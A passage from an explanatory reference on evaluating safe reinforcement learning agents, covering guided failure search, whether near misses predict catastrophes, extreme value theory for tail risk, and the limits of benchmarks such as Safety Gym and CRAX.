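The same network can help estimate the overall failure rate. The program tests risky starting conditions more often than they would normally occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. For example, if it tests a condition 100 times as often as normal, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. Estimating the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving agent.

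The search works only if the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. Suppose early versions of the humanoid fall when they start in a twisted posture, while the final version falls only from one unusual upright posture. The network will concentrate on twisted postures and may miss the upright one, so the estimated failure rate can be far too low. Uesato and colleagues found, however, that the method worked well on both of their tasks.

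A simpler search repeats the starting conditions that led to failures in training. It often found failures much faster than random tests did, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those conditions and could still fail from others.

Failure search evaluates a finished policy and doesn't make its training safer. It needs control over the starting conditions, and it can't choose random events later in the episode. But it is a practical way to test the filters and recovery policies discussed in this reference, whose early training data usually contain plenty of failures.

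### Can near misses predict disasters?

The best argument for the benchmarks is that they let researchers compare mechanisms quickly and with little compute. The full set of CRAX experiments takes two weeks on a single graphics processor, while Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent runs on Safety-Gymnasium would take almost a year. Such experiments can reveal a multiplier that adjusts too late or a critic that underestimates danger. A mechanism with these faults is unlikely to be reliable when the stakes are higher.

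Frequent, mild costs may also be near misses. If one contact in 1,000 leads to serious damage, a method that reduces contacts by 80% without changing that proportion also reduces expected serious damage by 80%. But the proportion can change. Suppose agent A makes 100 contacts, each with a 0.1% chance of serious damage, while agent B drives faster and makes 20, each with a 1% chance. B has 80% fewer near misses but twice as much expected serious damage (0.2 incidents instead of 0.1).

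Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from near misses. EVO fits a curve to the costs above a threshold:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ determines how slowly the curve falls. As ξ approaches 0, the formula approaches e^(−x/σ).

The estimated rate of catastrophes depends heavily on the tail's shape parameter, ξ. Suppose 1% of episodes have a cost above 50, the scale parameter σ is 20, and a catastrophe is a cost above 190. If ξ is 0, a catastrophe happens about once in 110,000 episodes. If ξ is 0.2, it happens about once in 8,000. Telling these values of ξ apart takes many high-cost episodes, which a safe agent rarely produces. EVO reuses high-cost episodes from earlier policies to reduce this problem, and in its reported experiments it had fewer violations during training than the baselines.

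Pérez Mendoza and Godin applied extreme value theory to a simulated financial problem in which a neural network trades to offset possible losses. The resulting policies behaved much like ones trained with an ordinary CVaR estimate under normal conditions, but lost less in extreme market scenarios. This is encouraging for tasks in which harm comes in degrees, but if the only signal is whether a robot fell, there are no intermediate levels of harm to extrapolate from.

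Benchmark results can also fail to hold in the real world when conditions change. The objects in Safety Gym are inspired by safety problems in robotics, but Ray and colleagues say they are not exact simulations of them. They suggest two tests that the standard benchmark omits. One moves a trained agent to an environment with different safety rules. The other gives it a new task under the same rules, and the agent might forget what it had learned about safety while learning that task.

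Results from agents with direct measurements may be too optimistic for real robots, which often depend on cameras. In CRAX, agents that learned from camera images earned less reward than agents with direct measurements and had more trouble staying within the cost limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed |
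|---|---|
| A method reduces mild violations on a simulated task | Several seeds and equal tuning for all methods |
| A policy fails less than once in a million simulated episodes | About 3 million failure-free episodes, or a guided search whose assumptions hold |
| A critic can warn of a catastrophe it has never observed | Tests on kinds of failure that are absent from all its data |
| Fewer near misses mean fewer catastrophes | A stable ratio between the two, including after the method changes the agent's behaviour |
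| A method is safe on a real robot | A simulator that reproduces the real causes of failure, and tests on the robot |

None of these results measures the safety of agents built on language models. The agents in these experiments mostly control wheels, joints or simple game characters, and the program checks a known safety rule at every step. An agent that writes text and uses software can cause harm that no such rule covers, and the harm may not appear until long after the action. Ray and colleagues mention misleading medical answers as a reason to study safe exploration, but Safety Gym has no task of that kind. Xue and colleagues use a language model only to write the cost function, and the agent they test is a simulated robot.
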